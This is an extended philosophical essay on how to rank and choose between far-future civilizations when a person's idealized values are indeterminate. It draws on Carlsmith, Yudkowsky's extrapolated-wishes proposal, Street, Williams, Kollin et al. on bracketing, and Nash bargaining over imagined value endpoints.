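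Chang thinks the difference between parity and incomparability also matters for choice. She holds that a person can justify choosing one thing over another only if the two are comparable. If P and Q were incomparable, then, reason couldn't justify choosing either over the other, but if they were on a par, it might. In the later paper she distinguishes three senses in which a choice can be rationally permissible, and argues that parity has a role in practical reasoning that incomparability can't have. This may not help someone who only wants a verdict. Ines's difficulty arises because none of "better", "worse" and "equally good" determinately applies, and learning that a fourth relation holds wouldn't tell her which future to hope for.

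On any of the readings, she also could not call Q's arrival a loss compared with P, or treat the two as equal and let a small advantage decide between them. Even if Q lost 45 points by every endpoint, she could say only that it had become much worse than before, not that it had become worse than P.

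## Whether some futures are condemned on every idealization

Ines can't rank preserved humanity against the joyful aliens, but she may not need that ranking to rule out the worst futures. Her possible selves could disagree about what people should build and still all reject some of the options. Carlsmith expresses this hope near the end of *On the limits of idealized values*. He thinks it would be a real mistake to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, because none of his "remotely plausible" idealized selves favours it. Similarly, a group that can't agree on a voting procedure may still unanimously reject one that makes everybody lose horribly.

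Elsewhere in the same passage, he claims only that it is unlikely that *many* of his selves would try to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as they can. The difference between "none" and "not many" matters for supervaluation, because a single dissenting idealization makes a verdict indeterminate. Suppose each run of reflection has an independent 1% chance of ending in approval of some horror. Ten runs would all condemn it about 90% of the time, a hundred runs about 37% of the time, and a thousand runs almost never. With the billions of simulated reflections that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to run one day, even a one-in-a-million chance of approval would produce thousands of dissenters. A determinate condemnation therefore requires showing that no admissible reflection ends in approval, or that a few dissenters don't matter.

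### Acting only where wishes agree

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal allows for some dissent. Under it, a powerful AI would act on humanity's extrapolated wishes only where they *cohere*. Coherence rises with the number of people who share a wish and how strongly they hold it, and falls with active opposition, though self-contradictory opposition counts for less. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. Where the extrapolation depends on decisions people haven't yet made, the AI should leave their options open.

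Yudkowsky was thinking of billions of people, but Ines could treat each of her endpoints as a voter. One eccentric endpoint could then no longer block a verdict that she supports at all the others. However, she would need to compare how strongly she wants something at different endpoints, and her scores don't allow that.

Yudkowsky also asks for less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Steering also closes off far more futures than a veto does, since vetoing ten out of a thousand leaves 990 open, while steering into a particular ten closes 990. Ines could therefore reasonably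 act against widespread suffering on weaker agreement than she would need to promote the joyful aliens. But this is a rule about caution, not a reason to think that her selves agree more about bad futures than about good ones.

By the time he finished the paper, Yudkowsky no longer wanted these rules in the AI's starting procedure, because a demand for wide agreement could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He still thought the rules might suit a pleasant society. Ines would face a similar problem if she acted only on unanimous verdicts. She would leave things as they are wherever the verdicts differed, and she has no reason to think she would want that on reflection.

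### Three candidates for universal condemnation

Vast suffering seems most likely to be condemned on every idealization when nothing good accompanies it. That is the case in T (widespread suffering), which comes last at every endpoint in the five-futures example. Ines's idealized selves could disagree about a future with a trillion miserable lives and a thousand trillion wonderful ones. She would welcome it at an endpoint where she simply adds up well-being, and condemn it at one where no amount of joy makes up for torment.

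Even then, Ines could dissent without being a sadist. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80% of people would turn out to be selfish after extrapolation. They wouldn't vote to send themselves to hell, but they might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing. Ines could reach a similar position if reflection led her to care only about humans. She wouldn't enjoy the created minds' misery, but she would give it no weight, so she would accept any amount of it in return for slightly cheaper energy.

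The second candidate is a future without any experience, like Bostrom's rich and technically advanced economy with nobody to enjoy it. Ines condemns it, compared with a future of good lives, on any idealization where she values only what somebody feels or lives through. But she might have respectable reasons to dissent. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that knowledge, complex systems and feats of engineering might be valuable in themselves, and that nature or beauty might have value without being good for anyone. An Ines who accepted this could still prefer P (preserved human flourishing), which has knowledge and beauty too. She would dissent only if the unconscious economy had enough more of what she valued, which is possible after a million years of competition. Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self, whose ideal world probably wasn't conscious, would dissent outright,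 and so would an Ines who cared only about preventing suffering.

A static, monotonous future is the weakest candidate. R (uniform bliss) is the best of the five futures at the endpoint where Ines values pleasure, and people who had spent time in Carlsmith's bliss machines would probably agree with her, though most people would dislike a world that repeats one excellent experience forever. A dull future without the bliss is easier to condemn. If a future of mild, unchanging contentment scores 30 for pleasure, 20 for relationships and 5 for discovery, it ranks below both P and Q (joyful alien descendants) at all three endpoints. But this is partly because it has less pleasure and poorer relationships, so monotony alone doesn't produce a unanimous verdict.

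### What a longer list of endpoints costs

With the original three endpoints, S (competing replicators without experience) is determinately worse than P and Q. Suppose Ines might also come to prize growth and competition. At this fourth endpoint she gives P 20 points, Q 50, R 5, S 100 and T −20. S is the best of the five there, so it is no longer condemned on every idealization. T is still the worst.

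Suppose instead that at the fourth endpoint Ines coherently loves suffering for its own sake. She gives T 100 points, and she gives P 10 and Q 5 because a few people suffer even in those futures. She gives R and S 0. T is then no longer condemned on every idealization, but S still is, because nobody in S feels anything and so nobody suffers.

| Endpoints Ines admits | Is T worse than the other four? | Is S worse than P and Q? | Pairs ranked, out of ten |
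|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Those three and growth | Yes | No | 4 |
| Those three and love of suffering | No | Yes | 2 |
| All five | No | No | 0 |

With all five endpoints, the shared core is empty, and Ines can't even say that joyful aliens are better than widespread suffering. With only three, she has six verdicts, partly because she kept the list short. If she leaves out a careful way of reflecting because she dislikes where it ends, she should expect the remaining selves to agree with her.

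The verdict on T is also less secure than it looks from the second row. At the growth endpoint, Ines doesn't object to misery and ranks T last only because its suffering people build so little. If equally miserable, frightened people worked harder and spread faster, so that their future scored 60 for growth, it would beat P, Q and R at that endpoint, and only S would still be better by all four endpoints. Ines could then say that a future in which nobody feels anything would be better than this one, but not that a good human future would be. All four endpoints had led to the same verdict on T, but for unrelated reasons, one of which doesn't hold in the new case.

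Weighting the endpoints would soften these results. But Ines would need a reason to give love of suffering 1% rather than 20%, and that reason would probably be much the same as her reason for leaving the endpoint out altogether.

### Coherent people with terrible values

In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Sharon Street used the term *ideally coherent eccentrics* for people who hold bizarre or repugnant values without any confusion or inconsistency. One is an ideal Caligula, who wants to torture people for fun and whose other attitudes all fit with this. Another, from Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday.

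Critics use these characters against the view that a person's reasons depend on their attitudes. Caligula surely has a reason not to torture people, they argue, whatever he wants. Street defends the view, so she has to accept that an ideal Caligula might have no such reason. According to a reader's comment on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), part of her reply is that we should set aside our linguistic intuitions about the case. Subjectivists could also define "should" so that "Caligula shouldn't torture" is true when we say it, but Carlsmith doesn't think this changes much, since Caligula still wouldn't be making a mistake by his own values.

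If the man's indifference ends at midnight on Monday, he will regret having scheduled an agonizing operation for Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts Street's point that his earlier and later selves would effectively be at war. Ines could exclude an endpoint like his because of this conflict, without objecting to what he values. She can't exclude Caligula in this way, because Caligula's victims are other people and he never changes his mind.

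But an ideal Caligula could make no mistake and still not be one of Ines's idealized selves. On Street's view, reasons depend on where a person starts, and Ines doesn't start where Caligula does. The question is whether *she* could come to love suffering through careful reflection. Brainwashing could make her love it, but few people would call that reflection. Harriet's case is more troubling. She wishes she didn't want her co-worker to suffer, and a procedure could make her consistent by removing that wish and keeping the cruel desire.

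Still, Harriet would have to change much more than that to prefer T to P. Wanting one co-worker to suffer is very different from wanting misery on every world. She would have to lose her affection for her friends and her sympathy for strangers, or value suffering so much that these no longer affected her choices. Ines can therefore exclude the lover of suffering for being too unlike Harriet, without claiming that this self has made an error. This reason was weaker against Greenie's eco-terrorist self, who kept most of Greenie's original desires.

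Ines might prefer a simpler rule and refuse to recognize any idealized self that horrifies her. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self, whatever procedure produced it. This seems right, but if Ines removes every self that approves of T, she has made the verdict against T unanimous rather than discovered that it is.

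The rule could also exclude selves who have learned something. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but he thinks even most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects that something in the future will horrify us too, however well things go. He guesses that humanity's extrapolated wishes would lead to a permanent ban on the darkest outcomes, but he refuses to list those outcomes himself, saying that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

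He also worries about designers who keep rejecting results until they find one they like. If extrapolating from actual people turned out badly, he would let the designers try another starting point, such as an idealized human with a push towards altruism, but he suggests a total of about three tries. Choosing among three options gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. Similarly, before Ines learns what any idealized self thinks of the five futures, she could decide how different from her a self may be. She could then say which verdicts depend on that limit. "Widespread suffering is worse than a good human future, unless I could come to love suffering for its own sake" is weaker than the verdict she wanted, but few people would find the exception worrying.

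### Agreement about the worst and about the best

Supervaluation alone gives no reason to expect people to agree more about bad futures than about good ones, so any difference has to come from what they value. If Ines ranked five futures at random at each of three endpoints, the chance that all three rankings had the same future at the bottom would be 4%, and so would the chance that they had the same one at the top.

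One possible reason idealizations would agree more about the worst futures than the best is that a future can lack every good at once, but usually can't have the most of every good at once. Suppose a civilization has 100 units of resources, and Ines's three endpoints value pleasure, relationships and discovery respectively. The best choice by each endpoint is to spend all 100 units on the good it values, so no division is best by all three. But wasting all 100 is the worst choice by all three. This is a good reason to expect agreement about ruined or empty futures, as long as every endpoint values the existence of some good.

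People also disagree about which things are bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that engineers could design digital minds that never complain and that enjoy serving others. Ines might think a civilization built on such servants wonderful at one endpoint and monstrous at another. On some egalitarian views, making well-off people better off can be bad overall because it increases inequality. On other views, bad things weigh much more heavily than good ones, so a mostly joyful future with a little torment could count as terrible, though someone who weighed good and bad equally might think it close to ideal. Agreement about what is bad therefore seems likely to be wide for extreme cases, such as T, and much narrower for the mixed futures that are more likely to happen.

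MacAskill and Moorhouse use two priority lists to explain why early agreement doesn't guarantee later agreement. Two people with different values each list improvements to the world in order of importance. Both lists start with ending easily curable diseases, then extreme poverty. The lists may match until the world is far better than it is today, but eventually they diverge. From then on, following either person's list leads to a near-best future by that person's values and rules out a near-best future by the other's.

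Ines's endpoints could share a list in the same way. In this invented example, each column has its own scale:

| State of the world | Value if Ines prizes pleasure | Value if Ines prizes discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 |
| After every improvement on both lists | 10 | 10 |
| At the end of the pleasure branch | 1,000 | 30 |
| At the end of the discovery branch | 30 | 1,000 |

By both endpoints, the shared improvements make the world ten times better, and either branch is better than stopping at the fork. Ines can therefore say determinately that people should make those improvements and shouldn't stop there. But if civilization takes the pleasure branch and she prizes discovery, the future would be good by her own standards but reach only 3% of the value it could have had.

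When she condemns a future, she might be making any of three claims. The first is that it is *bad*, meaning worse than an empty universe. If an empty universe scores zero by her original three endpoints, T is determinately bad. S isn't, because it scores zero for both pleasure and relationships and 20 for discovery.

She might instead say that a future is *worse than a stated alternative*. S is determinately worse than P, even though it isn't bad. This claim requires only an ordering, so it is the kind of verdict the shared core contains.

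To claim that a future falls *far short of the best*, Ines must know which future is best and how large the gaps are, not only which future is higher. P is the best of the five for relationships, but it has only 40% of R's score for pleasure and half of Q's for discovery, so whether it falls far short of the best is indeterminate. If each endpoint's best possible future were far better than any of the five, P would determinately fall far short, but so would Q and R.

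From what Ines knows, the first claim doesn't condemn the descendants who tend the slowly changing patterns. They are peaceful, and they presumably have experiences, since they mourn when a pattern fails. Nothing in her description suggests that they are miserable. To condemn them by the second claim, she would need to name an alternative that is better by every endpoint, and a human future like P may not be one.

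## Choosing between futures whose ranking is indeterminate

Ines may have to choose between futures even though her values don't determine how they rank. Suppose she has the deciding vote on a charter that will steer a civilization towards one of the five futures. Abstaining wouldn't help, because the other voters would then choose without her.

A natural rule is that an option is permissible unless some other available option is better by every admissible idealization. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) call this rule *maximality* in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. No future is better than P (preserved human flourishing), Q (joyful alien descendants) or R (uniform bliss) at all three endpoints, so Ines may vote for any of them. At every endpoint, P and Q are better than S (replicators without experience), and all the other futures are better than T (widespread suffering), so she may not vote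 for S or T. Kollin and colleagues argue that a stricter rule would forbid some options even though nothing better was available.

What Ines may choose depends on which options are available and which endpoints she admits. If she could choose only between R and S, she could permissibly choose S, because it has more discovery. If she admitted the endpoint at which she loves suffering, she could permissibly vote even for T. Deciding which idealizations are admissible therefore matters even more when she has to act than when she only ranks futures.

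*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) starts from a stricter rule, *Caprice*, which permits an option only if it is best on at least one admissible way of settling what is unsettled. Caprice and maximality agree about the five futures but differ over compromises. Suppose a sixth future scores 60 at every endpoint. No other future is better at all three, so maximality permits it. But R has more pleasure, P has better relationships and Q has more discovery, so the sixth future is never the best, and Caprice forbids it. This seems hard on someone who is torn between several values and wants to serve all of them fairly well. But Ines can't compare scores across endpoints, so she has no basis yet for calling 60 on each a fair compromise.

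### Two permissible steps to a loss

Both rules have problems when one choice follows another. Suppose the civilization is already heading for P, and Ines changes its course towards Q. Later she gets a chance to turn back, but changing course twice uses up resources, so the human future she can still reach is 10 points lower at every endpoint.

| Future | Pleasure | Human relationships | Discovery |
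|---|---|---|---|
| P, where she starts | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| Q, after the first change | 70 | 40 | 100 |
| P lowered by 10, after the second | 30 | 90 | 40 |

Each change is permissible on its own, because Q is better than P for pleasure and discovery, and the lowered P is better than Q for relationships. But Ines ends up with a future that is worse than the one she started with by every endpoint. If she kept going back and forth, losing 10 points each time, permissible steps could take her down to P lowered by 50, which still scores 50 for relationships against Q's 40. Philosophers call this kind of sequence a *value pump*, and some use it to argue that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options.

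The rule doesn't contradict itself here. Williams points out that two acts can each be permissible when doing both isn't. For example, it may be fine to date either of two people but not both at once. Ines's case is odd because she already knows about the first choice when she makes the second, and the second still looks permissible.

### Plans and past choices

One solution is to judge whole plans instead of single steps. Ines could stay with P, move to Q and remain there, or move to Q and come back. By every endpoint, moving to Q and coming back is worse than staying with P, so she rules out that plan and may follow either of the others. Kollin and colleagues favour a version of this approach that Rabinowicz calls *wise choice*. A plan is acceptable if Ines would never have a reason to abandon it on the way and no other plan that meets this condition leads to a better result. She has to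 remember what she turned down, which a purely forward-looking person would ignore, but she never has to choose an option that she ranks below another.

*Resolute choice* requires more, because Ines would have to carry out the plan she chose at the start even if she later reached a point where her own ranking favoured something else. Kollin and colleagues doubt that this is justified, since she would either be acting against her ranking or supposing that her intention had somehow changed it. The difference doesn't matter for P and Q, because remaining at Q doesn't conflict with any of her verdicts.

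Planning also requires foresight. Williams imagines a "hyperplanner" who decides in advance what to do in every situation that might arise. Real people can't do this, and he compares advising them to adopt the best such plan to advising a poor darts player to hit the bullseye from twenty metres.

He suggests that people can instead let their past choices limit their later ones. Ines would keep a list of the endpoints she still accepts and, whenever she acted, cross off those by which the act was wrong. If she leaves P for Q, she crosses off relationships. If she can later return to the lowered P, only relationships would favour returning, so she must refuse. She avoids the loss without having foreseen the offer, but she has also excluded relationships from all her later choices. If someone unexpectedly offered her the original P, she would have to refuse that too, although leaving P and returning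 to it unharmed is not a loss by any endpoint.

These solutions work best for a single agent. Charters for the far future take effect over thousands of years, so the people who leave P and the people who return to a poorer version of it may live centuries apart. The later generation might deny that it is bound by a choice it didn't make. Each generation could then act permissibly while the civilization ended up worse off by the standards of every endpoint. Preventing this would probably require an institution that kept track of earlier choices and had the authority to hold later generations to them.

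### Choosing at random and making up one's mind

Williams's main example is a man called Alpha, who cares only about what happens to himself. Alpha is about to enter a machine, and a person called Omega will come out. It is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers to take about $100 from Alpha now and pay Omega thousands later. The scores below show how good each choice is for Alpha:

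| Choice | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. But when his survival is indeterminate, he has no probabilities for weighting the columns. He would in effect be treating Omega as someone else if he always refused, however large the payment, and as himself if he always invested. Williams therefore explores the idea that Alpha should be inconstant, so that he would sometimes invest and sometimes refuse if he faced the same choice many times with his memory wiped.

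On this account, Alpha chooses at random, giving each act a chance equal to the share of admissible ways of settling the question that favour it. If Ines weighted her three endpoints equally and could choose only between P and Q, she would have a two-thirds chance of choosing Q. If R were also available, each future would be best at one endpoint, so her chance of choosing Q would fall to one third. These chances depend on weighting the endpoints equally, which she still has no good reason to do.

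Caprice treats choosing at random differently from tossing a coin. Suppose the broker adds 1 point to Alpha's score if he lets a fair coin decide. Tossing the coin is then worth 56 if Alpha is Omega and −94 if he isn't. Investing would be better in the first case and refusing in the second, so tossing the coin is never the best choice, and Caprice forbids it. Alpha has to choose for himself, even though the chances may be the same as with the coin. Williams admits this is puzzling. Maximality would permit the coin, since neither investing nor refusing is better than tossing it in both cases.

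The philosopher Adam Elga raised a related problem. Suppose the broker pays Alpha a little to wait five minutes before deciding. Alpha loses nothing by waiting, so he should wait. But if he knows that he will then choose at random, waiting has the same value as tossing the coin, and Caprice seems to forbid it. Williams is most attracted to the answer that Alpha should assume he will choose rationally. Waiting is then worth 101 if he is Omega, because he will invest, and −89 if he isn't, because he will refuse. In both cases, waiting is better than deciding immediately.

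Williams thinks this answer is consistent only if Alpha, besides picking an act, makes up his mind about whether he is Omega. This means forming a new belief on arbitrary grounds and letting it guide his later choices. Williams calls this *mind-making*, but his whole theory doesn't depend on it, since Alpha could also follow a consistent plan without changing what he believes.

If Ines made up her mind in this way, voting for P would involve coming to believe that P is the better future by her idealized values. Carlsmith similarly suggests that deferring to one of his possible selves would be more creation than discovery. But it is hard to see how Ines could sincerely hold her belief while knowing that she might just as easily have formed the opposite one.

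### Why indeterminacy needs its own theory

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams explains why he doesn't treat indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty, although doing so would be simpler because theories of choice under uncertainty are already well developed. Suppose you may have promised at a party to vote for Mary, and you now think Fred is the better candidate. If you have forgotten what you said, you can ask the other guests and hope to learn that you made no promise. But if you remember every word, and what you said was a borderline case of promising, there is nothing more to find out about whether you promised.

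Small advantages also matter more under ordinary uncertainty than under indeterminacy. If you thought two charities had exactly the same expected value, an extra penny for one of them would settle the choice, but a small improvement to P doesn't make it better than Q.

Some philosophers think that borderline cases involve hidden facts. Timothy Williamson, for instance, holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know, because slight changes in how people use a word would move its boundary. Williams thinks this explanation doesn't suit moral words. If a distant community used "permissible" to guide and criticize behaviour as we do, but applied it to different acts, we would think that they disagreed with us about what is permissible, not that their word had a different meaning. The boundary of "permissible" therefore doesn't seem to move with usage as Williamson's explanation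 requires.

Williams's own rule is that a choice is permissible if it is not determinately impermissible. No one can criticize such a choice from a neutral position. A critic who blames Ines for voting for P has to assume that another future is better, which is indeterminate. Williams uses the same reasoning to defend mind-making. It is indeterminate whether the belief Ines forms is accurate, so a critic can't call it a mistake without taking a side.

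Permissible choices aren't always equally wise. Suppose you have promised to bring a bird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. It is indeterminate whether bringing the fork would keep the promise, so the rule permits it. But a conscientious person would bring the spoon, because it certainly keeps the promise. Ines has no option that safe among P, Q and R. Williams thinks it is reasonable for her to feel uneasy, since even if she stands by her choice, she could easily have made the opposite one in the same way.

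Williams doesn't claim to have settled the matter, and he takes seriously a rival theory on which people should choose whatever is permissible to the highest degree. Under that theory, with equal weights, Ines would always choose Q when P and Q were the only options, instead of choosing it two-thirds of the time.

### A small gain and two closed boxes

So far, Ines has known which future each vote would bring about. In *Take the Sugar* (2010), Caspar Hare considers someone who lacks this knowledge. You have two things that you can't rank, even if a dollar is added to either one. A coin toss decides which goes in the left opaque box and which in the right, and then someone adds a dollar to the right box. Hare argues that you should take the right box, because it offers the same chances of the same things, plus a dollar.

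We can replace the two things with P and Q and the dollar with 5 points at every endpoint:

| Coin toss | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | P: 40, 100, 50 | Q plus 5: 75, 45, 105 |
| Tails | Q: 70, 40, 100 | P plus 5: 45, 105, 55 |

The right box has a higher expected score by every endpoint: 60 against 55 for pleasure, 75 against 70 for relationships and 80 against 75 for discovery. If Ines applies maximality to these expected scores, she must take it.

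The opposing argument is that Ines already knows she would have no verdict between the boxes' contents if she opened them, whether the coin landed heads or tails. After heads, for example, she would find P in one and a slightly improved Q in the other. Miriam Schoenfield defends this reply in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (2014), arguing that if you are certain that neither option is better than the other, you aren't required to choose either, even if every way of completing your values favours the same one. Williams acknowledges that if she is right, her argument also refutes his own model.

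Whether the reply works for Ines depends on why P and Q are unranked. If they are incomparable or on a par, neither box contains the better future, and Schoenfield's argument applies. If their ranking is vague, one box does contain the better future, so Schoenfield's condition isn't met and Ines should take the right box. Taking the right box also seems reasonable in the other two cases, since taking the left one would lose her 5 points and gain her nothing identifiable.

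Many present choices resemble the choice between the boxes. Nobody knows whether a new school law makes P or Q more likely. If the law were exactly as likely to favour one as the other, its immediate benefits would have the same role as the dollar and could settle the choice.

### Setting aside what one cannot compare

Real choices rarely involve probabilities as clear as those of a coin toss. Kollin and colleagues discuss Andreas Mogensen's example of a donor choosing between a charity that protects children from malaria and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. The malaria charity seems much better, but saving lives may also increase the population, which could speed up progress or use up resources.

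In one illustration, a donor can buy nets worth 10 to one child or pay for a wish worth 1 to another. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if she pays for the wish, and somewhere between 30% and 80% if she buys the nets. The wish has an expected total of 6, while the nets have one between −60 and 15. Maximality permits either option because the nets could be better or worse than the wish. Under *bracketing*, the donor sets aside future generations, because she can't tell which option is better for them, and chooses the nets because 10 is more than 1.

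Kollin and colleagues represent the donor's beliefs with a set of probability functions. One option is better than another for a group of people if its expected total for the group is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. In the simplest version of bracketing, the donor leaves out each person for whom she can't compare the options and adds up the results for everyone else.

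This version can give absurd results. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Ben or Cal, depending on an event the donor knows nothing about. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever man A would have left out. The donor can't say which option is better for Ben or for Cal, so she ignores them both and chooses A for Ann's sake. But B always produces a total of 20, compared with 11 for A.

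Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to start with groups of people. The donor finds every group for which she can compare the options and to which she can't add anyone without losing the comparison. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for all these groups and better for at least one. In the case of Ann, Ben and Cal, she can compare the options for all three together, so she chooses B. In the charity case, the largest such group is the two children, so she still chooses the nets.

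The main difficulty is that either version can rank options in a circle. In this example from the paper, the donor again knows nothing about how likely the event is:

| Option | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The donor has to leave out the second person when she compares X with Y and when she compares Y with Z. X then beats Y by 2 to 1, and Y beats Z by 1 to 0. But she can compare X and Z for both people together, and Z is better whether or not the event happens. X therefore ranks above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. A donor who followed this ranking through a series of offers could end up exchanging X for a slightly worse version of it.

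Kollin and colleagues avoid such losses by applying wise choice first. The donor discards any plan that fails by the ordinary ranking, without bracketing, and uses bracketing only to choose among the plans that remain. She may then have to act against the bracketed ranking at some stage. They suspect that their version may sometimes fail to recommend gathering useful information, and they don't claim that it is the best possible.

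The paper leaves indeterminate values aside, though it suggests that bracketing could apply to moral uncertainty and to people with several competing values. The formal part is easy to adapt by replacing the probability functions with Ines's endpoints. Suppose one charter leads to P and also cures a disease today, while another leads to Q without the cure. Ines can't rank P and Q, so she would set the far future aside and vote for the cure. The circular ranking carries over too, because the last two columns of the table could instead show the value of the far future as judged by two different endpoints.

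The justification carries over less well to Ines's case. The donor ignores future generations because she can't tell whether the nets would help or harm them. Ines knows exactly what each charter would do, so if she sets the far future aside, she ignores a strong reason for P (its human relationships) and a strong reason for Q (its discoveries). Brian Hedden has objected to a similar principle, arguing that reasons which fail to settle a comparison needn't cancel out, so there may be no tie for a smaller consideration to break. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes a view of reasons that they reject. Their reply is more convincing in the donor's case than in Ines's, because Ines understands the reasons and the donor has little idea what they are.

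Ines could try setting aside endpoints instead of parts of the future. The largest groups of endpoints that agree on how to rank P and Q are pleasure and discovery together, which favour Q, and relationships alone, which favours P. Because these groups disagree, she cannot use bracketing to choose between P and Q.

### When expected value is indeterminate too

The donor's problem comes from her probabilities and Ines's from her values, but the lack of a single correct way to idealize may affect both. *Whose expected value?*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, discusses people who talk about "the" expected value of a project as if it were a fact about the world. It interprets them as meaning the value that an ideal version of themselves would expect, given the same evidence but much better reasoning.

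The essay calls its principle *Ideal Reflection*. Let E be a person's own expectation and E* the unknown expectation of the ideal reasoner. For any two quantities X and Y, such as the total welfare that two projects would produce:

E[X] > E[Y] if and only if E[E*[X]] > E[E*[Y]].

What the ideal reasoner would expect depends on how it chooses its starting probabilities, which requires some process of reflection. The essay cites Carlsmith's argument that probably no such process is privileged. It concludes that if the ideal is indeterminate, our own expectations may become more indeterminate too, which would leave us clueless about more of our choices.

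For example, suppose everyone agrees that a project is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that a safe alternative is worth 40. One ideal version of Ines gives the project a 60% chance of success, and another gives it 30%. Its expected value is 60 on the first estimate and 30 on the second, so it is indeterminate whether the project is better than the alternative, even though everyone agrees about values. If each of her three endpoints could be combined with either probability, a verdict would be determinate only if it held on all six combinations.

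If Ines didn't know which of the two ideal versions was correct, and thought them equally likely, she could average their estimates. The project would be worth 45, and she should choose it. If there is no fact about which version is correct, she needs to assign weights to the versions to average their estimates, and she has no more basis for those weights than for weights on her endpoints.

Ines could reject Ideal Reflection and defer to someone who reasons only somewhat better than she does, but she would then have to choose which better reasoner to trust. She might also hope that ideal reasoners with the same evidence would disagree less about probabilities than about values, because events can show that a forecast was poor. That hope is reasonable for next year's harvest, but she will never see what happens to a civilization a million years away, and reasoners who start with different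 probabilities could continue to reach different answers.

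## Bargaining between divergent idealized values

People who can't settle a disagreement by argument often bargain, and Ines could imagine her possible selves doing the same. Each endpoint gets a delegate, a version of her who holds those values, and she asks what policy the delegates would agree on. The pleasure delegate likes R (uniform bliss) best, the relationships delegate P (preserved human flourishing), and the discovery delegate Q (joyful alien descendants). Supervaluation doesn't rank these futures. But if the delegates would settle on one policy, Ines has a reason to choose it, even though there is no fact about which delegate is right.

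### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for predicting or recommending the deal that parties should reach. It uses the outcomes available to them, each party's scores for those outcomes, and the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Write *u*ᵢ(*a*) for party *i*'s score for outcome *a*, and *d*ᵢ for what *i* gets if the talks fail. Among the outcomes that leave nobody worse off than failure, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the one that maximizes the product of the parties' gains:

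(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ(*a*) − *d*ₙ)

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, compare a deal that gives two parties a gain of 4 each with one that gives them 2 and 6. The totals are the same, but the products are 16 and 12, so the rule favours the equal deal. They also set out the four conditions that only Nash's rule satisfies:

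- Changing the scale on which a party's scores are written doesn't change the deal.
- No other available outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Parties in identical positions get the same.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change their choice.

The first condition suits Ines because she can't compare scores across endpoints. If she multiplied every discovery score by a thousand, every product would be a thousand times larger, and the same deal would still have the largest product.

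Nash's rule needs more information than supervaluation, because it uses the size of the gaps between futures at each endpoint as well as their order. One way to measure the gaps is to ask each delegate about gambles. The discovery delegate gives Q 100 points, P 50 and S (competing replicators without experience) 20, which means she is indifferent between P for certain and a gamble with a 37.5% chance of Q and a 62.5% chance of S. An endpoint that ranks futures but not gambles over them can't be included in the bargaining.

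### From moral theories to endpoints

Philosophers have mostly applied bargaining to a related problem, moral uncertainty, in which someone thinks that each of several moral theories might be true. Nick Bostrom and others suggested a *moral parliament*, in which delegates for the theories decide together what the person should do. Newberry and Ord developed the idea in 2021. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe the delegates as voting, and consider the original proposal underdeveloped.

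Voting would not help Ines much. If each delegate votes for her favourite future, P, Q and R get one vote each. If they vote on one pair at a time, Q beats both P and R by two votes to one. Neither method accounts for how much each delegate cares.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use Nash's rule instead of voting. They raise each theory's gain to the power of the person's probability for that theory, which gives more probable theories more influence. Suppose there are only two options, each theory ranks a different one higher, and failure to agree gives each theory its worse option. Bargaining then amounts to a lottery that selects each theory's preferred option with that theory's probability. A good third option can change this result. If the first two options score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the two theories, and a third scores 0.7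 on both, the rule chooses the third outright whenever each theory has a probability between 30% and 70%.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare bargaining with the more popular approach of averaging the theories' scores, weighted by probability, and choosing the option with the highest average. Unlike bargaining, averaging requires a way to put the scores on a common scale. But bargaining can treat very different choices as equally good. A donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals may want to divide the money, and Nash's rule can support that. The rule rates it just as good to toss a suitably weighted coin and give everything to the winning cause, which few such donors would accept. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one form of averaging. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral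 Uncertainty* (2024), as more neutral, quoting it as finding bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

Under moral uncertainty, one theory may be true, and a compromise protects the person against backing the wrong one. When the parties are Ines's endpoints, none of them is correct, and the reason to compromise is instead that it gives some weight to each of the things she could equally well come to value. This is arguably a better reason, though anyone who permits only options that are best at some endpoint will still object.

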